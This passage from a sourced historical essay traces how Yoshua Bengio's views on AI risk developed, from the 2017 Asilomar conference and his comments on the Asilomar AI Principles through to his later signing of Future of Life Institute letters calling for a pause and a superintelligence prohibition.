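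Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in July 2026. They keep the predictor separate from the code that acts. They label most of the training text as someone's claims, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them, and they never reward it for the effects of its predictions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. Wiblin also reports the criticism that AI is advancing so fast that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

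In 2017, Bengio treated the demand for active AIs as a reason to teach them human values. By 2026, he wanted to build an honest predictor first and then an agent on top of it.

### What impressed him

After the conference, Bengio gave his impressions to Conn, who published them on 19 January as *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017). The first highlight Bengio mentioned was the economics. He particularly liked the talk by Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University, and he thought the data on automation hinted at what was to come.

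He also said that the discussions of safe AI had "left a strong impression" on him. He had heard "not just discussion about fear" but a lot of interesting technical work, and he called Russell's proposals "pretty well thought out" and inspiring. *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), a blog post, gives the title of Russell's talk as "Provably Beneficial AI". Russell's general approach, which he later explained in *Human Compatible*, is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. This is close to the method on Bengio's own slide, and it gave a machine learning researcher something to work on. Two years earlier Bengio had complained to the press about fear-mongering, so it makes sense that a technical treatment appealed to him more than warnings had.

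One talk, on military AI, alarmed Bengio. Heather Roff-Perkins, a researcher at Oxford, gave it in a tone he found quite different from the rest, and he thought people needed the "wake up call". He had not realised that armed forces were already choosing words to obscure how they used AI in weapons. He had signed FLI's letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, so he already opposed them, but at Asilomar he learned that governments might describe them in ways that made a ban harder to apply.

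Bengio thought the conference had neglected misuse. Conn paraphrased him as saying that most speakers, including Russell, had concentrated on an AI that does not do what people meant. He thought misuse, already his greater worry in 2016, might become a bigger problem as the technology grew more powerful. Asilomar seems to have given him a second concern alongside misuse.

Conn then suggested that Bengio had not been thinking about AI safety quite as much before the conference. "True," he replied. He said the meeting had been useful "in the context of doing this grant" and for understanding the people who worked on AI safety, "not a community I really knew before". He had already signed two FLI letters in 2015, evidently without being closely involved with those people.

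### The grant

Bengio did not tell Conn which grant he meant. It may have been an award that Open Philanthropy, an American funder, announced in July 2017. It was probably not one of FLI's, because many of FLI's grant winners spoke at the workshop before the conference and he did not.

Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years for technical research on potential risks from advanced AI. Bengio led the institute, known as MILA. He and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University received $800,000. The Université de Montréal share came to $400,000 a year, the amount Bengio had said he could make good use of for safety research.

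Open Philanthropy wanted more good research on AI safety and more people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Many of the most talented researchers in the field passed through Bengio's laboratory, so a grant to him could interest a group of students in AI safety. He had proposed several projects, but Open Philanthropy left him free to choose others. Some of its technical advisers had reservations about parts of his plan. This did not worry Open Philanthropy much, though it said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising.

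If this is the grant Bengio meant in January, he was already working on it, or at least on the application, when the conference took place, so the conference cannot be what first led him to seek money for safety research. However, only the timing and the subject suggest that it is the same grant. Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, a record kept by Open Philanthropy's main funder, dates the award to May 2017, which is still four months after the interview.

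The conference may have contributed to the grant. Open Philanthropy was one of its sponsors, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, attended. But in its account of the process, Open Philanthropy says it met Bengio and several of his students during its "recent outreach to machine learning researchers", and does not mention Asilomar.

### Whether Asilomar changed his mind

In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a commenter called the grant "a pretty large change of mind" for Bengio. The commenter had spoken to him at a conference three years earlier and found him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue". The commenter credited FLI's 2017 conference with the change. The comment is first-hand evidence of Bengio's attitude in about 2014, but not of what changed it over the next three years.

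Another person in the same thread said that David Krueger, who ran AI safety meetups at MILA, had "played a significant role" in getting Bengio more interested. Krueger has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when he learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012, he was already worried that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. He said he went to study under Bengio partly to find out whether the experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it".

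Krueger's comment on V_V's post is the best evidence that Bengio's views changed before Asilomar, since a later reply dates the comment to 2016. Krueger based it on several conversations with Bengio, and he thought that LeCun's and Ng's views had changed too. He knew Bengio well and wrote before anyone could credit the conference with the change, but he cared about the cause and may have been inclined to see progress. He did not say how much Bengio's views had changed, and he doubted that attitudes in the field were changing fast enough.

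Bengio later played down Krueger's influence. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, a podcast interview recorded in autumn 2023, he recalled supervising Krueger's master's degree and knowing about his concerns. "I didn't really pay too much attention to this," he said, because dangerous AI seemed far away. He added that five or ten years earlier he might have answered that "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want".

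That recollection is a little unfair to the Bengio of 2017, who told Conn that getting computers to follow human morals was "a hard question" and left it open in his slides. It also fits awkwardly with his statement in the 2023 FAQ that he had been interested in catastrophic risks for about a decade. But he may well have found the question interesting without feeling it was urgent.

It is documented that Bengio knew about the concern before Asilomar, that he was introduced there to the people working on it, and that he accepted money to do safety research a few months later. That the conference led to the research is only an inference, and the reference to a grant in his January interview counts against it. More likely, Krueger and others had already made him receptive, and Asilomar gave him technical ideas and contacts. He was still calling runaway self-improvement "science fiction" in 2018,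 so neither influence had made him fear for humanity's survival.

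## The Asilomar AI Principles and Bengio's endorsement

The Future of Life Institute wanted the Asilomar conference to produce a common statement as well as talks. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the aim was to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". The result was the Asilomar AI Principles, which Bengio signed with some reservations.

### How FLI drafted the principles

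The organisers began by reading reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of principles. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and they then revised the list heavily.

At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list in breakout sessions. They improved existing principles, added several new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all attendees on every version of every principle. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

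This threshold did not require anyone to support the whole list. Conn named fewer than 160 participants, so about 15 people could have rejected any one principle without removing it. If a different 15 had rejected each principle, every participant would have rejected at least one of the first eleven. FLI's account gives only the threshold, so it doesn't show how Bengio voted.

FLI published the finished principles online in January 2017 and invited anyone to sign them. CSER (2017) counted more than 1,500 signatures by the end of the month. FLI wrote in its newsletter that it hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". FLI's account of the drafting quotes Bengio as one of the researchers who had signed.

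The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall into three groups. The five "Research Issues" include the goal of creating beneficial rather than "undirected" intelligence, and a request that teams cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The thirteen principles on "Ethics and Values" cover topics such as privacy, human control and finding out why an AI system caused harm. The last five, on "Longer-term Issues", include the only mentions of existential risk and superintelligence.

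### Why Bengio signed

Bengio told Conn that he had signed because researchers needed to send a message. He "didn't agree with all the wordings" but found the principles as a whole "quite aligned with what I think". He liked the idea of a collective statement because he did not think the media or decision-makers represented how his colleagues understood the issues. He added that researchers had some authority and should use it.

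These reasons fit his complaints about press coverage in 2015 and 2016. A statement by researchers gave him a way to correct the public picture of his field without writing it himself.

He also had a more personal reason for taking part. He said he would be much more comfortable with his technical work if he knew he was acting responsibly, which to him meant talking to politicians and journalists. "We can't leave it in the hands of just the usual people," he told Conn.

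### His comments on individual principles

Bengio spoke most warmly about principle 15, that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates. He called himself "a very progressive person" and said that dignity and justice required redistributing wealth. He feared that AI would worsen the concentration of wealth and power that had occurred over the previous 30 years.

He also thought that equality would make AI safer. He saw people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain as one of the greatest dangers, and thought this was more likely in a violent and unequal society. He therefore saw shared prosperity as "very central to the safety question". He offered no evidence for the link between inequality and misuse, and his argument does not cover an AI that acts against its makers' intentions.

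Bengio's reading of principle 15 was stronger than its wording. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, pointed out that a society could satisfy the principle while sharing the benefits much less equally. He wrote that sharing could mean subsistence payments for people who lost their jobs to AI and enormous wealth for the owners of the systems.

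Conn published no quotation from Bengio on principle 18, which opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and wrote that his signature on the 2015 weapons letter "says it all". That letter went further than the principle by calling for a ban. On principle 12, that people should be able to access, manage and control the data they generate, Bengio said only, "I agree with that."

Bengio doubted that it was technically feasible for AI systems to explain their decisions in the way some people wanted. Conn did not link these remarks to a numbered principle, but they bear most directly on principle 8, under which an AI system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can check. A neural network reaches its answer by combining a very large number of internal values, and few of them correspond to anything a judge would recognise as a reason.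 Bengio warned that a careless rule might "end up barring machine learning from publicly used systems". Principle 8 would not have had so broad an effect, since it covers only judicial decisions, but a stricter law might.

Bengio did share the concern behind such rules. He did not want the complexity of AI to be used to abuse minorities, or people who have no way to understand how a system works. He called this "a serious social rights issue" but gave no alternative solution.

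Hibbard thought the principles on transparency were much too narrow. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems, so that the public could see how those systems affected them. His proposal is compatible with Bengio's objection, because a company can publish a network's purpose, code and training data even if nobody can explain a particular decision the network makes.

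### Value alignment

Bengio's last comment concerned principle 10, on value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. In the Future of Life Institute's account, the Berkeley computer scientist Anca Dragan expected robots to "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do" rather than revolt, and said people therefore had to specify the world they actually wanted. The 2015 research priorities document illustrated the same problem with a robot vacuum cleaner.

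Alignment is partly the technical problem of getting a machine to adopt a set of values and partly the moral and political problem of choosing them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference and signed the principles, observed in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that some people's values are bad, so an AI that adopted any values its owner chose could still do harm.

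Under principle 10, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured" to match human values throughout their operation. Bengio agreed, "except 'assured' is maybe strong", and suggested wording "along the lines of 'we'll do our best'". He thought complete alignment might be impossible because many human values are innate rather than learned from experience. He therefore doubted that a machine could learn them from data, and thought people might also struggle to put them into words through philosophy or introspection.

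This was an honest view of the difficulty, but the change would have weakened the principle by allowing designers who had done their best to build a highly autonomous system that they could not show to be safe. People who worried about superintelligence also believed that perfect alignment might be out of reach, and this was a main reason for their alarm. In 2017 Bengio agreed with them about alignment but did not share their alarm, presumably because he thought such powerful systems were far away.

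### The long-term principles

Conn's published interview contains no comment from Bengio on principles 19 to 23, so readers can judge how well those principles fitted his doubts only by comparing their wording with what he said elsewhere.

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus about them. It gives no date for human-level AI, so someone who thought that was decades or centuries away could accept the principle. Bengio refused to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

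Even so, the principle bothered Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington whose views resembled Bengio's. Weld told FLI that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions, but he thought the principle implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who like Weld signed the principles, wanted researchers to assume that AI would become "maximally capable" and prepare for it, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case. This goes well beyond the text, since a person can avoid assuming a limit without assuming there is none.

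Principle 20, "Importance", is that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and that people should plan for and manage it with care and resources to match. The word "could" makes this easy to accept, and Bengio was unlikely to deny that human-level AI would matter. A sceptic might still ask how much planning was appropriate so early, because the principle does not specify an amount.

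The tension is greatest in principle 21, "Risks", which requires people to plan for and reduce the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact is normally the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Lin worried about applying this to extreme cases, and imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a probability of only 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 lives. If the calculation also includes, say, a quadrillion people who might otherwise be born, the expected loss rises to ten million. The result therefore depends far more on whether future people are counted than on anything known about AI.

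A sceptic can accept the formula and assign disaster a low probability. But Bengio argued mostly about timing, and a distant disaster can still be likely. The word "especially" also gives extinction the kind of prominence he had criticised in the press. He could have endorsed the principle as a rule for weighing risks while disliking its emphasis. This may have been one of the wordings he had in mind, though he never identified it as one.

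Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It applies if someone builds such a system, but doesn't predict that anyone will. Bengio thought in 2016 that people did not build AI this way, so he could have agreed to the rule without changing his view. It is less clear that he would have thought the subject deserved a place on a list of 23, given that he was still dismissing the idea a year later. Read literally, the principle also misses part of the danger he described in 2024, because a company can use AI to speed up its research without designing any one system to improve itself.

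Principle 23, "Common Good", is also conditional. If developers build superintelligence, it should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit everyone rather than "one state or organization". This closely fits Bengio's fear of concentrated power. Lin approved of it too, but called it perhaps the most ambitious of the principles because people would first have to agree on a common set of values.

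So someone with Bengio's doubts could sign all five principles without contradicting himself. Principle 21 would have been the hardest to reconcile with his wish for public debate to focus on nearer-term problems.

### Criticisms of the principles

Many critics found the principles vague. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) asked what would make an exchange between researchers and policymakers "healthy", as principle 3 requires. It also observed that undirected intelligence might be beneficial and firmly controlled AI might be harmful. Hibbard asked how designers should balance the values of people whose interests conflict. By 2019 there were at least 84 similar statements of AI ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) warned that agreement on high-level principles could "hide deep political and normative disagreement".

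Lin thought the vagueness was acceptable at this stage. He saw the list as a "meta-analysis" that consolidated earlier proposals from groups such as the White House and the engineers' association IEEE, and he expected that clarifying it would take work. Broad wording was probably also needed to reach 90% support. Lin's defence is reasonable for a starting point for discussion, but the vagueness makes the signatures poor evidence of agreement on anything specific.

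The principles also had no means of enforcement. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes this as a general weakness of such codes, since company ethics boards usually cannot veto projects and professional computing bodies cannot seriously punish members. Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine and argued that AI developers had no equivalent of doctors' duty to their patients, long-established professional norms and legal accountability. In 1975, biologists had met at Asilomar to discuss the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms, and their conclusions helped to form official US safety guidelines the next year. Quartz observed that the 2017 conference, by contrast, "only has principles".

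Lin largely conceded this criticism, saying that norms were "much better than nothing" but that society would be "in for a rough ride" if it relied mainly on them. California's legislature later gave the principles some official standing. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy, describes a resolution supporting them as guiding values. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and places no duties on AI companies.

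Blue and Hogan objected mainly to who had taken part. FLI chose the participants, many of whom had a financial interest in AI, and the wider public could not influence the agenda. They argued that the process strengthened industry's control over AI policy and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major priority now. Hibbard, who was not invited, thought that he and his colleagues could have argued for a strong transparency principle if they had attended.

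Blue and Hogan made some mistakes about the conference. They put attendance at over 1,000, several times the number of people FLI named. They also listed Meredith Whittaker among the absent industry critics, but FLI's caption to the group photograph includes her. Kate Crawford, another prominent critic, spoke on a panel about AI and law. Only one of the 23 principles mentions existential risk, so the subject dominates the list less than they suggest. Their central point still holds, because a few critics at an invitation-only meeting are no substitute for public participation.

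Blue and Hogan thought technical experts already had too much influence over how society dealt with AI, whereas Bengio thought researchers had left the subject to politicians and the media.

The critics and Bengio also disagreed about what a signature meant. Hibbard thought signing would indicate acceptance of what the principles left out, "and hence I will not sign". Bengio signed a text he partly disagreed with because he wanted to send a message. By his standard, the signature shows that he supported the general direction and was willing to say so alongside FLI. It is weak evidence of his view on any one principle, and his comments to Conn are a much better guide to his views on the subjects they discussed.

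### What later FLI texts asked of him

Bengio later signed FLI texts with much more definite demands. FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Bengio is first in FLI's list of prominent signatories. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, he signed on 29 March.

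The letter quotes principle 20 of the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar AI Principles. It then argues that "this level of planning and management is not happening", because laboratories are in an out-of-control race, and concludes that a pause is necessary. Somebody who had signed the principles in 2017 could still reject both the claim that planning was inadequate and the call for a pause, since the principle did not specify how to judge whether planning was adequate or what to do if it wasn't.

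In April 2023, Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that his opinion had changed. "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago," he said.

Bengio's reasons were nevertheless close to his 2017 comments. He worried most about people using AI to manipulate politics, and about power concentrating in a few individuals, companies or countries. He thought human misuse of AI was likely to cause harm, and that longer-term risks from AI itself were harder to predict but worth studying. He again wanted public money for socially useful AI. In 2017 he had told Conn that industry had steered research towards better phones and advertising.

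Bengio also said that signing a letter on a specific subject did not commit him to his fellow signers' other opinions, and that he was "not aligned" with much of what longtermists had written. He wanted people to weigh every risk by its size and estimated probability, which is very close to the formula in principle 21, but he stressed that distant risks were more uncertain and that present suffering was more tangible.

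Blue and Hogan report that the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticized the letter as fear-mongering, the kind of complaint Bengio had once made himself. On his blog, Bengio addressed whether the letter was too alarmist, replying that even the leading experts could not be certain that such powerful tools would never be used catastrophically.

FLI's next major demand, released on 22 October 2025, went further. The one-sentence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Bengio among the signers.

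Principle 23 allowed developers to build superintelligence if they served the common good, but did not specify who would decide whether they did. The 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on the developers. Russell, who also signed it, argued that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. It would still have the same effect as a ban until its conditions were met.

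FLI's press release for the statement, which its website dates to March 2026, quotes Bengio's explanation (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He thought AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". He said scientists therefore had to find out how to design systems that were "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through either misalignment or malicious use. In 2017 he had found the word "assured" too strong, but eight years later he was asking for something at least as demanding.

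Bengio is also the first signer named on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of an FLI meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The declaration opposes a race to replace people in most jobs and decisions, partly because it would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions". Bengio was already worried about concentrated power when he talked to Conn about shared prosperity.
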